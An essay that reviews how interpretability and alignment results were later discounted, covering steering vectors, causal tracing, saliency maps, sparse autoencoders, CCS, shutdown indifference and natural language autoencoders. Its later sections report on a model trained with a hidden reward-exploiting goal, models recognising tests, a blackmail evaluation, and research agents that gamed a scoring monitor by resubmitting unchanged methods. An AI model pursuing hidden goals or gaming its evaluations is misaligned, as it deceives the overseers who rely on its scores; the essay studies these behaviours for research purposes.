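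Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, therefore measured the effect on each input. They tested a popular variant of the method, which averages the difference over many pairs of answers, on 40 datasets of multiple-choice questions. In each question, one answer showed a trait such as sycophancy and the other did not. The researchers added the vector at seven strengths $\lambda$, from −1.5 to 1.5, and recorded

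$$m(\lambda) = \text{score of the answer with the trait} - \text{score of the other answer}.$$

They defined *steerability* as the slope of $m$ with respect to $\lambda$. A negative slope means the vector pushes the model away from the trait it is supposed to strengthen.

On several datasets this happened for almost half of the inputs. An average can easily hide it. If the slope is 2 for 55 inputs out of 100 and −1 for the other 45, the average is

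$$0.55 \times 2 - 0.45 \times 1 = 0.65,$$

and a paper that reported only this number would say that the vector worked.

Some of the variation came from the question format. A vector might work better when the answer showing the trait was "B" rather than "A", or "Yes" rather than "No", even though Tan and colleagues had balanced these options when they made the vector. The option that worked better also differed between datasets, so no single correction would have removed the problem.

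Steering vectors that worked well with the original prompts mostly kept working when the researchers changed the instructions, with a correlation of 0.89 on one model and 0.69 on the other. But they transferred less well when the new instructions changed how the model behaved without steering. This is a problem because people usually want to steer a model towards something it doesn't normally do.

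Tan and colleagues tested only two models, used only multiple-choice questions, and did not test Turner's original method, which needs a single pair of prompts. Their findings do not overturn the results on weddings and film reviews, but they undermine the assumption that a method gives dependable control because it works well on average. Turner and colleagues had partly guarded against this assumption by limiting their causal claims to the contexts they examined.

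The original paper's prompting baseline was also weak. In a test of whether steering made text less toxic, prompting raised one model's toxicity score from 0.134 to 0.200. Steering lowered it to 0.112, slightly better than the 0.122 of the best rival method. Turner and colleagues cited steering's better results than prompting as evidence that steering may bring out abilities that prompting can't. When AxBench later compared the two approaches on 500 concepts, prompting did far better.

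Researchers still can't say in advance which behaviours a steering vector will control. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) looks for predictors in the geometry of activations, such as how closely the activation differences for individual examples align. It leaves open whether many steering methods fail because they don't match how models represent some behaviours, and calls predicting steerability from a description alone a long-term aspiration.

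Unreliable vectors can still be useful in research. When Anthropic suppressed Claude Sonnet 4.5's recognition of tests, it wanted to know whether the rate of misbehaviour would rise, and an average is enough to show that. But an operator who relied on a vector to keep every conversation honest would need it to work on nearly every input.

### An edit that works for another reason

A method can do what its inventors say while their explanation of it is wrong. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, wanted to find where a language model stores facts. Their technique, *causal tracing*, runs the model three times:

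1. The model completes "The Space Needle is in downtown" normally, with "Seattle".
2. The researchers add random noise to the words "Space Needle", and the model usually loses the answer.
3. They repeat the noisy run but restore the original activations at one place in the model.

If the restored activations bring the answer back, they presumably carry the fact. In one example, the model gave "Seattle" a probability of 0.923 normally and 0.001 with noise. If restoring one set of activations raised it to 0.462, the tracing effect would be

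$$\frac{0.462 - 0.001}{0.923 - 0.001} = 0.5,$$

or half of what the noise had destroyed.

Over 1,000 facts, the effect was strong in the middle layers at the last piece of the subject's name. It came mainly from the feed-forward parts of those layers, which process each position in the text separately. Meng and colleagues concluded that these parts store facts, and tested this by editing one. Their method, ROME, treats the layer's weights $W$ as a lookup table in which a key $k$ ("Space Needle") retrieves a value. Leaving out a correction for how keys usually overlap, the edit that makes $k$ retrieve a new value $v$ ("Paris") is

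$$W' = W + \frac{(v - Wk)\,k^\top}{k^\top k}.$$

For the edited key $k$, $W'k = Wk + (v - Wk) = v$. If another key $q$ is at right angles to $k$, then $k^\top q = 0$, so $W'q = Wq$ and the value stored for $q$ doesn't change. On one standard benchmark, 99.8% of the edits produced the new answer.

This success would confirm that tracing had found the right place only if editing worked less well elsewhere. Meng and colleagues had compared layers using averages over many facts. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) compared layers fact by fact, using 652 facts known to GPT-J, a 28-layer model.

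Tracing located many of these facts outside layers 4 to 9, where ROME and its successor make their edits, but the edits still worked. ROME's average success was 99% at layer 6, its default, and above 96% at every other layer tested except the last. At layer 6, facts with a stronger tracing effect were slightly *harder* to edit, with a correlation of −0.13.

| Information used to predict an edit's success | Variation explained |
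|---|---|
| Tracing effect | 1.6% |
| Choice of layer | 94.7% |
| Both | 94.8% |

Editing succeeded so often in almost every layer that tracing had little variation left to predict, and the 94.7% probably reflects mainly how badly editing worked in the last layer. But the explanation remains weak, because tracing also added little when Hase and colleagues tried erasing facts, strengthening them, and forcing the right answer from a noisy prompt, with four editing methods. In these tests the choice of layer explained only 58.5% of the variation on average, and tracing never added more than 3.2 percentage points.

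Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit in one layer can override information that the model has gathered in others. In their view, many layers could store a fact, and some happen to do so. Meng and colleagues had similarly conjectured that any middle layer could store any fact equally well. If so, nobody should have expected tracing to identify the best middle layer for a particular fact. But edits near the beginning or end of the model, which the conjecture did not cover, also worked.

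ROME and part of the tracing result remained useful. Hase and colleagues accept that tracing shows where activations carry information about a fact, and that ROME works better at the last piece of the subject's name than at other positions, but they reject using a successful edit to prove where the model had stored the fact. Their evidence comes from two fairly small models and short factual statements in English.

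Researchers have since used the tool more than they have taken up the criticism. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (2024) applied ROME to a different type of network and measured how well it worked at each layer. *Representation Shattering in Transformers* (2024), a study of the damage that edits can do, still used causal tracing to choose which layer of a small artificial model to edit. *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (2025) was still discussing the inference itself.

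### Maps from a random network

A researcher can easily add a random control to a study of saliency maps by randomising the network's weights and drawing the maps again. When Adebayo and colleagues did this in 2018, Guided Backpropagation and a related method, Guided GradCAM, produced the same maps as before. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) reports that only two of the tested methods fully passed the checks.

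With gradient times input, a popular method, a map can look right without depending much on what the network has learned. The method multiplies each pixel's brightness by the gradient, which measures how strongly a small change in that pixel would affect the network's answer. In a row of five pixels, for example, the third and fourth might belong to a white digit on a black background.

| | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 | Pixel 4 | Pixel 5 |
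|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Gradient, trained network | 0.2 | −0.5 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| Map, trained network | 0 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0 |
| Gradient, random network | −0.6 | 0.3 | −0.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Map, random network | 0 | 0 | −0.4 | 0.8 | 0 |

Both maps highlight the digit, because multiplying by zero removes the background whatever the gradients are. *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019) shows this with a real network trained on randomised data, where the outline of a handwritten 3 stayed visible in the map. The sign of pixel 3 changed, which a numerical comparison might detect even if a viewer didn't. In some of Adebayo's tests, the numerical comparison and the visual impression disagreed.

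The multiplication also explains why some methods deserved to be reconsidered. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) removed the multiplication from several methods and found that every method that used unmodified gradients then responded to randomised weights. Guided Backpropagation alters the gradients, so this finding doesn't defend it. *Don't Get Me Wrong* (2022) describes 2021 work by Yona and Greenfeld, which showed that the result of the check also depends on the data, and that researchers shouldn't rank saliency methods by this check alone.

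Adebayo's check has outlasted many of the methods that failed it. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) introduces an image classifier with built-in explanation maps and applies the check to them, finding that the maps change considerably when the weights are randomized. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), a textbook, presents the check as a necessary condition that even the most naive explanation method should meet. The condition is not sufficient. A program that ignored the picture and drew a pattern calculated from the network's weights would also meet it, because new weights would give a new pattern.

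## Who saw the weaknesses at the time?

Some readers asked for better baselines as soon as these results appeared, months before anyone published the comparisons. Only what people wrote at the time is good evidence of foresight, because people can easily convince themselves they always doubted a result once it has been discounted.

### Ten predictions about one paper

On 5 May 2024, about two weeks before Anthropic published its SAE paper on Claude 3 Sonnet, the interpretability researcher Stephen Casper registered ten predictions about what it would contain. He scored them in *EIS XIII* (2024), which he posted as "scasper" on the day the paper came out. The full wording of the predictions is preserved on the Manifold prediction market *Will at least 8 of Stephen Casper's 10 accomplishments for SAEs happen*.

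| What the paper would do | Casper's probability | Did it? |
|---|---|---|
| Have people judge whether the texts that activate a latent make sense together | 99% | Yes |
| Turn hand-picked latents up or down | 95% | Yes |
| Give a hand-picked demonstration of a useful type of task | 80% | Yes |
| Find and fix a harmful behaviour that the SAE's training data covered | 25% | No |
| Fine-tune a model through its SAE and beat baselines such as LoRA | 20% | No |
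| Show that a model loses unforeseen harmful abilities when it runs through its SAE | 20% | No |
| Detect anomalies without any examples of them | 15% | No |
| Use changes to SAE latents for adversarial training | 10% | No |
| Find and fix a new fault that the training data didn't cover | 5% | No |
| Make arbitrary edits, not chosen to suit the SAE | 5% | No |

Casper gave the paper $1-p$ points for each thing it did and $-p$ for each thing it didn't do, where $p$ is his probability:

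$$(0.01 + 0.05 + 0.20) - (0.25 + 0.20 + 0.20 + 0.15 + 0.10 + 0.05 + 0.05) = -0.74.$$

The paper did 3 of the things to which he had assigned probabilities, 0.74 fewer than the 3.74 he had expected. He concluded that it had underperformed his expectations, but his probabilities support this only weakly, because if the seven unlikely items were independent, there was a 33% chance that the paper would do none of them.

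The predictions also concern which experiments one company would publish, and a paper can omit a test that its method would have passed. Casper's reasons are better evidence of foresight. Before he saw the paper, he wrote that the first three kinds of experiment would not show that SAEs could compete with other techniques. He also doubted that removing a harmful behaviour with an SAE would work as well as screening the training data.

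After reading the paper, Casper praised its "brilliant experiments" but complained that Anthropic kept presenting hand-picked examples instead of beating baselines on practical tasks. He noted that the paper left out earlier work on interpretability illusions, including work by Bolukbasi and colleagues. When a commenter asked whether steering counted as a practical task, he replied that a proper test would fix a list of edits in advance and compare SAEs with fine-tuning and other ways of making them. He admitted that a fair comparison would be difficult because an SAE needs so much computing power before anyone can make the first edit.

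Other readers found more specific weaknesses. In the comments, Aaron Scher asked why nobody had checked whether changing the sycophancy latents affected scores on sycophancy benchmarks. He also found texts that were clearly about AI risk but only weakly activated the latent for it, and worried that a monitor based on such latents would miss too much. Burget (2024), in *Quick Thoughts on Scaling Monosemanticity*, doubted that one latent stood for Rwanda, since it wasn't active on the word "Rwanda". AIZI (2024), in *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, thought it was great that the method worked on a commercial model, but worried about naming latents after the examples that activated them most.

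A commenter defended the paper by arguing that outsiders could run the missing comparisons but could not have trained SAEs on a model like Claude. People outside Anthropic did run most of the comparisons of early 2025, mainly on open models. Anthropic also did some further testing in *Evaluating feature steering* (October 2024), which described the earlier steering experiments as qualitative and presented a case study of social bias.

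Casper also wondered whether Anthropic's interpretability work was partly "safety washing", meaning research that makes a company look safe without making its models safer. The later experiments have no bearing on this charge, which is about motives. As evidence of harm, he cited a policy memo in which the venture capital firm a16z claimed that recent advances had resolved the "black box" problem. Neel Nanda replied that a16z was to blame for the claim, not Anthropic's publicity. Casper said this was basically fair but still thought that the paper's headline claims had contributed to the misconception.

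### What the optimists expected

On the day the paper came out, the New York Times quoted Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic whose team did the research. He said that many challenges remained, but "the thing that seemed scariest no longer seems like a roadblock". It is hard to judge whether he was right, because he didn't say what SAEs would be able to do, or by when. In July he published "The Next Five Hurdles" in Anthropic's informal research notes.

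Later in 2024, Nanda posted a public forecasting question on whether SAEs or a similar method would beat baselines on a practical task within a year. Forecasters put the probability at 63%. Casper thought this was too low. He also gave a 60% chance that the next SAE paper from Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI would find and fix a harmful behaviour as well as fine-tuning and unlearning methods could.

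The critic who had asked for baselines in May had become more optimistic than the crowd by the end of the year, shortly before most of the published comparisons turned out unfavorable to SAEs. He wasn't necessarily wrong about Nanda's question, since SAEs did beat four alternatives at generating hypotheses in 2025. But his 60% forecast fits poorly with the negative results Google DeepMind published next. A member of the company's team had warned him that "the next paper" was a fragile criterion because it depends on what a team decides to publish together.

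Traders on Manifold bet on whether researchers would publicly achieve at least eight of Casper's original ten items by 26 May 2025, on a model about as good as Claude 3 Sonnet. The market resolved to "no". This was a demanding test, because it required at least five of the seven items that Anthropic's paper hadn't achieved.

### Objections to CCS

According to a review later posted under Burns's December 2022 announcement, OpenAI's alignment team was very excited about the CCS paper, and Eliezer Yudkowsky called it "Very Dignified Work!"

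Burns had described the main weakness in the announcement itself. He wrote that the paper did not show that anyone could distinguish what a model believes from what a human would say, and he worried that CCS might find the human view. But he expected to be able to fix this. He argued that a model would have little reason to keep track of what Bill Gates in particular would think unless the prompt asked about him. He usually imagined that one to three bits of extra information, enough to choose among two to eight candidates, would identify the model's own view.

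This exception arguably covers Farquhar's later experiments with Alice, because the prompts introduced her explicitly. Burns had foreseen the problem but thought it would be fairly easy to solve.

The first commenter, who to judge by Burns's reply was also working on eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), found it "pretty unsurprising" that CCS could compete with asking the model directly. A model is likely to represent something very close to the answer it is about to give, and a probe that finds this hasn't necessarily found any hidden knowledge. The commenter therefore wanted to know how far CCS went beyond the model's own answers, and estimated that it closed about half of the gap to a probe trained with labels. On the paper's average scores, it closed only about a quarter:

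$$\frac{71.2 - 67.2}{83.7 - 67.2} \approx 0.24.$$

The commenter didn't take the shortfall as proof of failure, because labels may also specify the probe's task. Burns replied that he had been surprised unlabelled activations were enough to compete at all. In *My reservations about discovering latent knowledge*, aizi also thought the 4-percentage-point gain was too small, and gave "proper calibration of hype" as one reason for writing.

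However, the first commenter was less worried about the fault that later mattered most. The commenter agreed with Burns that if truth had a very simple representation, other truth-like features would not be a big problem, and stricter consistency checks could rule out the rest. Farquhar and colleagues later proved that any yes-no property can satisfy the consistency condition in CCS. Another early reader came closer to identifying this problem. This reader suspected that the model might contain a "human simulator" and asked for a check during training that would select against it.

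Burns and the first commenter also made slightly different forecasts about superhuman models. Burns gave a probability of 75–80% that such a model would represent the truth of statements no human can check in much the same way as current models represent ordinary facts, or that developers could easily modify it to do so. The commenter thought this was more likely than not, at least for some time after models surpassed humans. Neither forecast can be scored yet, so the decline of CCS doesn't show that either was wrong.

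### Objections to utility indifference

The earliest objections to utility indifference came from readers of Armstrong's own forum posts. In a comment on Arbital's entry on the method, a reader complained that indifference treats symptoms and leaves out intellectual humility. This is a good objection but weak evidence of foresight. The entry calls Armstrong's proposal flawed and lists the 2015 paper as further reading, so the comment probably came after Armstrong, who invented the method, had helped publish its failures.

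The commenter thought two other ways of getting an agent to accept shutdown were more natural: giving it a principled way of being uncertain about its values, or having it adopt its users' preferences about when it should shut down. The commenter thought both would probably work if researchers could solve the rest of the AI control problem, which is a large condition. The off-switch game later developed a version of the first idea, but that version failed for Carey's robot with the sign error. The commenter was right about what indifference lacked, but may have underestimated how hard it would be to supply.

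### When people changed their minds

| Case | Claim | Early published doubt | Proponents or users had lowered their estimate by | Who did the discounting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utility indifference | 2010 | Comments on Armstrong's forum posts | 2014, when MIRI announced the paper on its failures | The inventor and his co-authors |
| CCS | December 2022 | Comments on Burns's announcement | December 2023, when the Google DeepMind team published its doubts | Researchers who had hoped to use it, along with outside critics |
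| SAEs | October 2023 for small models, May 2024 for Claude 3 Sonnet | Casper's predictions of 5 May 2024 | March 2025, when Google DeepMind's team cut back its research | Users and former advocates, along with outside groups |

In the two recent cases, about ten to twelve months passed between the main claim and the change of mind. CCS's inventors were slower to give it up than the people who had hoped to use it. One of them was still defending the method against Roger's criticism in 2023, though Burns later helped develop a successor. Anthropic still uses SAEs.

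Rivals played a smaller part than one might expect. In *The Sparse Autoencoders bubble has popped, but they are still promising*, agarriga attributes much of the enthusiasm for SAEs to Nanda's charisma and the many young researchers he mentored. Yet Nanda co-authored Kantamneni's critical comparison, submitted in February 2025, and his team announced its change of direction the following month. Researchers who had spent a year on SAEs had good reason to want them to succeed, which makes their negative results more credible.

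Peer review did not reliably reveal weaknesses sooner. Casper suggested that reviewers normally limit overselling and pointed out that Anthropic's interpretability team didn't submit its work to them. But Burns and colleagues' paper passed peer review at ICLR 2023, a leading machine-learning conference, and its comparison with plain PCA still drew little attention until Scott Emmons wrote about it.

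### How much is a correct doubt worth?

Researchers express doubts about nearly everything, so it is easy to find somebody who was right about each of these results. *Methodological disaster zone*, an annotated rap song about a mock feud between advocates of SAEs and of causal methods, pokes fun at interpretability researchers for worrying too much about methods and minor setbacks. If good results attract about as many doubts as bad ones, a doubt is almost no evidence that a result is weak.

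Suppose researchers later discount 30 out of 100 hailed results. Critics had published doubts about 27 of those 30, but also about 56 of the 70 that held up. A published doubt would then have raised the probability of a discount only from 30% to 33% (27 out of 83). A more selective critic who objected to 18 of the 30 and only 14 of the 70 would be well worth listening to, because 18 out of 32 objections, or 56%, would be right.

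Nobody has counted doubts in this way for alignment research. The three main cases can't provide the numbers, since they were chosen because they were later discounted. A count would also have to include doubts about work that lasted. For example, Yona and Greenfeld criticized Adebayo's sanity check, which researchers still use.

The early critics' records are mixed. Casper acknowledged that some of his earlier predictions about interpretability had been wrong, and he became more hopeful about SAEs at what turned out to be a bad time. The first commenter on CCS correctly questioned the size of the improvement but underestimated the problem of other truth-like features. The reviewer who recorded OpenAI's excitement had expected CCS to fail outright and was pleasantly surprised by its positive results. A reader who simply followed the sceptics would have dismissed CCS before learning that contrast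 pairs work.

Some critics specified an experiment, which made their doubts useful regardless of their track record. In May 2024, a researcher with access to the model could have run the sycophancy benchmarks Scher asked about and tested a list of edits fixed in advance, as Casper requested.

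## Which warning signs recur, and what do they say of results from 2026?

Any reader can question a new result as Scher and Casper questioned Anthropic's SAE paper. Five questions cover most of the weaknesses that researchers later found in utility indifference, CCS, SAEs and the smaller cases:

1. Does a random or arbitrary substitute pass the same test?
2. Does the simplest available method do as well?
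3. Did the researchers choose the examples for display?
4. Do they measure success by a stand-in for the goal?
5. Does the proposal assume something as hard as the problem?

| Question | Utility indifference | CCS | SAEs | Saliency maps | Causal tracing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Substitute passes? | It rests on proofs, not tests | Any yes-no property can reach zero loss | Partly random SAEs score nearly as well | Guided Backpropagation ignores randomised weights | Edits work in layers that tracing doesn't pick |
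| Simplest method as good? | No, simply joining the two goals fails | PCA comes within about a point | Linear probes detect known concepts better | An edge detector draws similar maps | A fixed default layer works almost every time |
| Examples for display? | It needed none | No, it used ten existing datasets | Yes, above all the Golden Gate Bridge | Partly, since people trusted maps that looked right | No, it averaged over 1,000 facts |
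| Stand-in for the goal? | A three-step model stands in for a real agent | Accuracy on answerable questions stands in for knowledge | Reconstruction stands in for finding features | A convincing look stands in for an explanation | A successful edit stands in for a location |
| Assumes something as hard? | Yes, a definition of safe shutdown | Yes, a way to recognise the model's own beliefs | Partly, a way to check what latents mean | No | No |

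Every case relies on a stand-in for the goal, so the fourth question does little to separate weak results from strong ones. A more informative question is whether the stand-in has ever improved while results on the goal itself got worse.

All five cases lost standing, so it is worth trying the questions on a result that held up.

### Emergent misalignment

In 2025 Betley and colleagues fine-tuned (further trained) OpenAI's GPT-4o on examples of insecure code written without any warning to the user. The model then gave alarming answers to questions unrelated to code, such as that AI should enslave humans. They called this *emergent misalignment*. Their headline figure of about 20% misaligned answers came from a handful of prompts they had selected, and a language model scored the answers. The answer to both the third and fourth questions is therefore yes.

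But Betley and colleagues also fine-tuned control models, one on secure code and another on insecure code that the user had requested for a security class. Neither showed much emergent misalignment, so fine-tuning on code isn't enough to produce it. Other teams have since reproduced the effect in other models and with other kinds of harmful training data.

Using selected questions did little to weaken the paper's claim, because a few striking answers are enough to show that narrow training *can* make a model misbehave broadly, though they are a poor guide to how often it will. Someone who claims that a method works needs to know how often it works, and selected examples can be badly misleading about that, as they were with steering vectors. Chosen examples and stand-ins are therefore weak warning signs on their own. Betley and colleagues addressed the question about substitutes with control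 models, which suggests that a good answer to that question counts for more. The fifth question doesn't apply because they reported a problem, not a solution. One surviving result can't establish how reliable any of the signs are, but it does show that a finding can be sound even when two of them are present.

### How natural language autoencoders work

An SAE turns activations into a list of latents that somebody still has to interpret. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) turns them into English. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, build one from two copies of the model they want to study. One copy becomes the *verbaliser*, the tool that Anthropic had used on Claude Mythos Preview. It receives the activations $h$ from a single position in a text and writes a few short paragraphs about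 them. The other copy becomes the *reconstructor*, which sees only those paragraphs and tries to reproduce the original numbers. Training makes the error as small as possible on average:

$$L = \|h - R(V(h))\|^2.$$

Researchers report the result as the fraction of variance explained. Always guessing the average activations scores 0, and a perfect copy scores 1. If guessing the average gives an error of 0.5 and the NLA gives 0.15, the fraction is 1 − 0.15/0.5 = 0.7. Anthropic's NLAs reached 0.6 to 0.8.

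Untrained copies wrote nonsense, so the team first had Claude Opus 4.5 read snippets of text and guess what a model reading them might be thinking about. The team trained the two copies to translate between activations and these guesses, then began training them on reconstruction. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that nothing in the formula requires the paragraphs to be true, or even readable.

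### An audit with baselines

The team tested its NLA on the model that Marks and colleagues had built with a hidden goal. This version of Claude Haiku 3.5 was trained to exploit supposed flaws in the systems that score chatbots. For example, it puts chocolate in recipes because it has learned that these systems reward it. SAEs had helped earlier auditors of this model, though perhaps mainly by leading them to training documents that pointed to the goal.

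This time some of the AI agents acting as auditors had no access to the documents. According to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary for general readers, agents with an NLA found the hidden motive in 12% to 15% of attempts. Without one, they succeeded less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools. SAEs trained on general text did not reliably help. This is much closer to a fair comparison than those in the first SAE papers, and the simpler methods did worse on this task.

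The result still comes from one model with one planted motive, and the agents usually failed. An NLA trained on a later layer did not detect the motive at all. When agents could search only the documents from the first stage of training, they found the answer almost at once with a plain search, and the NLA added nothing. The team had also extended its grading rules to give credit for evidence from inside the model, which seems reasonable but favours tools that supply such evidence.

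The most striking use of NLAs is to estimate how often a model recognises that it is being tested, but there are no correct answers to check the estimates against. NLA explanations suggested that Claude Opus 4.6 recognised a test on 26% of the problems in a well-known coding benchmark, compared with under 1% of real conversations. To check the measure, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues rewrote tests to look more realistic and used steering vectors to strengthen or weaken the model's recognition of tests. The measured rates mostly moved in the expected direction. But in a test of whether Claude would resort to blackmail, NLA explanations showed less awareness than the model openly expressed, because the team had sampled only 50 positions from each long answer. The figures are better for comparing tests than for estimating how often the model recognises one.

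### Would an invented explanation pass?

Suppose a verbaliser describes every text about dogs as a text about bread, and the other way round, while the reconstructor has learned to undo the swap. If $\pi$ is the swap, then

$$R(\pi^{-1}(\pi(V(h)))) = R(V(h)),$$

so the error is exactly that of the original pair, although the descriptions are now wrong. The same holds for any reversible relabelling. As with the theorems about CCS, this establishes only that such a solution exists, and the head start makes it unlikely that training would end up there. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, draw the general lesson that a description can contain enough information to pick out an activation and still be wrong about it.

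Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested for hidden codes by paraphrasing the explanations, shuffling them and translating them into French. Reconstruction got only slightly worse, which is good evidence against a code in the wording. It doesn't show that the explanations are true, because a false explanation stays false when translated.

*How robust are natural language autoencoders* (2026) reports an experiment in which researchers asked Claude for false statements about each text. They used these statements as an arbitrary substitute in the initial training of a natural language autoencoder (NLA), then trained it as usual.

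| Head start | Variance explained | True claims after the head start | True claims after full training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude's best guesses | 0.70 | 21% | 7.6% |
| False statements | 0.68 | 0.08% | 0.7% |

The NLA that began with falsehoods reconstructed the activations almost as well as the normal NLA, although almost nothing it wrote was true. Training on reconstruction also made the normal NLA less truthful. One likely reason is that both kinds of explanation usually quote the last word of the text correctly, and reconstruction depends heavily on that part. In a quick side experiment, an NLA that started from only the final paragraph of Claude's guesses reached 0.67.

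Training did remove nearly all of the irrelevant material when Claude worked a love of Carthage into its guesses. The study used a small, fairly old model and little data, and Anthropic's NLA for Opus 4.6 makes true claims much more often. About 64% of its claims about a text's theme were true, as were 24% of its claims about details, even though its reconstruction score was slightly lower, at 0.61. A reconstruction score alone is therefore little help in deciding whether to believe an explanation.

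*Can activation verbalizers surface an internal chain of thought?* (Hu and Greenblatt, 2026) tries another substitute. The models in this study had to answer maths problems without written working, so any reasoning had to happen in their activations. Hu and Greenblatt asked Claude Sonnet 4.6 to make up explanations from the problem statements alone. A single made-up explanation usually reconstructed the activations less well than the real one, but the best of ten matched it. A verbaliser could therefore reach its score by identifying the problem and guessing the rest. For the 45 easier problems that Gemma got right, 76% of the explanations at least hinted at some relevant reasoning, but only 16% looked like a chain of thought. The study used publicly available NLAs for open models, and Hu and Greenblatt think better reconstruction might fix some of the failures.

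Better reconstruction doesn't always make explanations more informative. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) tracked several auditing skills during training. All of them improved dramatically in the first 100 steps. After that, explanations became less informative about a model's mathematical methods and about the period in which a book was written, even as reconstruction kept improving. This kind of divergence makes it worrying to use reconstruction as a stand-in for informativeness. Bazzani and Mossing could reduce false claims by having a language model reward true ones, but when they did this throughout training, the explanations became vague.

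### Reading the transcript instead

In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) compared NLAs with the simplest method, reading what the model wrote. They began with odd behaviour in ordinary conversations. Gemma, for example, misdescribed the range of a short random-number function in 26 of 30 attempts, but in only 1 of 30 after the researchers renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b".

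An AI agent then had to predict whether such an edit would change the behaviour. Agents with access to an NLA as well as the transcript did no better than agents with only the transcript, and neither SAEs nor a question-answering tool for activations helped. The result was the same for agents built on three families of AI model. The NLA's explanations usually included both the cause and the behaviour, but they linked the two causally in only 0.6% of the cases where the cause did lead to the behaviour.

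Karvonen and colleagues suggest that the NLA helped with the hidden goal and not here because a planted goal leaves ideas in the activations that stand out by appearing nowhere in the conversation. The cause of a natural quirk is usually some detail of the conversation, which anyone can read. A favourable outside result fits this explanation. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) recovered the secret word from most of a set of models trained to conceal one.

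Karvonen and colleagues also re-examined four cases in which an NLA's output had suggested the cause of a model's behaviour. In one, an early version of Opus 4.6 answered an English prompt in Russian, which the team had traced to faulty training data. They report that Claude Opus could guess all four causes from a description of the behaviour alone. The people who wrote the descriptions already knew the causes, which may have made them easier to guess, but three of these people had also worked on the original NLA paper and had little reason to understate its value.

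Other tests suggest that the choice of reader matters. Bazzani and Mossing asked a small model to identify a writer's native language, a blogger's age group and the period of a book. It usually did better when it read NLA explanations of its own activations than when it read the text, so the explanations contained information that was in the model but that it couldn't readily report. Claude Opus 4.8 did much better than the small model just by reading the text. An auditor with a stronger model may not need the NLA for such questions, but the developer of the strongest model has no stronger one to use.

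Anthropic advises its researchers to look for recurring themes, distrust single claims and confirm findings by other means. Used this way, an NLA only supplies leads. Taking its statements about a model's thoughts at face value would first require an independent way of knowing those thoughts, the same problem CCS ran into. These studies leave open whether an NLA can reveal a motive that nobody planted and that a careful reader of the transcript would miss.

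### AI agents that fix alignment failures

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen Yueh-Han, Jiaxin Wen and Jan Hendrik Kirchner had agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 try to train bad behaviour out of small open models. Five agents worked in parallel on each of ten failures, including sycophancy, deception and leaking private information. Each agent read the literature, proposed a training method, trained the model for about half an hour, received a score and tried again, for up to 48 hours.

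The score measures how much of the possible improvement a method achieves. On a benchmark where the untrained model gets $b$ and the trained one gets $s$, with a maximum of 1, it is

$$c = \frac{s - b}{1 - b}.$$

Going from 0.6 to 0.8 scores 0.5. The agents had to raise the geometric mean of $c$ over three to five benchmarks. Scores of 0.9, 0.9 and 0 give a mean of 0, so an agent couldn't succeed by ignoring the hardest benchmark. A separate check rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

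For all ten failures, the winning method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. If the training had no effect, this would happen about once in a thousand times. The gains carried over to larger models, and mostly to conversations in which another AI tried to provoke the bad behaviour. These results would be hard to explain by a lucky choice of examples.

The comparison with people is much less reliable. Twenty-eight researchers, with an average of two and a half years in AI safety, each spent up to eight hours on ideas for seven of the failures, and the best agent method beat the best human idea on all seven. But the researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents' figure is the best of about 150 scored attempts. If 150 equally good methods had random scoring errors with a standard deviation of 3 points, the top scorer would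 look about 8 points better than it was, compared with about 3 points for the best of four. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both scored above zero and passed the check on general abilities. Researchers who had seen those results could have adjusted their methods and tried again, as the agents did. Chen and his co-authors acknowledge both problems and do not treat the result as a direct comparison.

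Some agents tried to exploit the noise. A monitor flagged 39 of 1,601 attempts as cheating, and in 26 of those the agent had resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping to get a higher score by chance. None of the flagged attempts became a reported result, but the agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection, and the count leaves out any cheating the monitor missed.

The headline results only partly answer the first two questions, because they compare the trained models with untrained ones. A stricter control, based on the secure-code model in the work on emergent misalignment, would be to train the same models for as long on unrelated data and see whether their safety scores also rise. The simplest rival to the agents' methods is a published method used unchanged. On sycophancy, 98% of the agents' proposals built on the same known approach, and removing their survey of earlier research lowered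 their score from 29.4% to 20.7%, although that was a single run. Testing a published method alongside theirs would help show how much their many rounds of revision added to the existing literature. The code and benchmarks are public, so other groups can run both comparisons.

In the study's most ambitious test, Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours preparing training data for an early version of Opus 4.8. This raised the early version's score on an automated audit to 65%, compared with 72% for the released model. The audit score is a stand-in for alignment, and the agent had been optimising it all along, so the result is weaker evidence than a score on an unseen benchmark. The study also did not test whether any of its improvements survive extensive further training on other tasks.

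The approach assumes that somebody already has a good test for the failure. Bowkis and colleagues had warned three months earlier that automated alignment research could look convincing and still contain errors that neither people nor agents notice, even if no agent is trying to sabotage it. Chen and his co-authors accept the warning for research that people can't easily judge, and chose failures for which a benchmark can be used to judge the results. The assumption is modest for sycophancy or deception, which already have benchmarks. For a failure that is new or very rare, writing the test could be most of the work. Chen and his co-authors suggest that AI could turn a few examples of a newly discovered failure into a realistic test, but someone would then have to check that the test measures the right thing.
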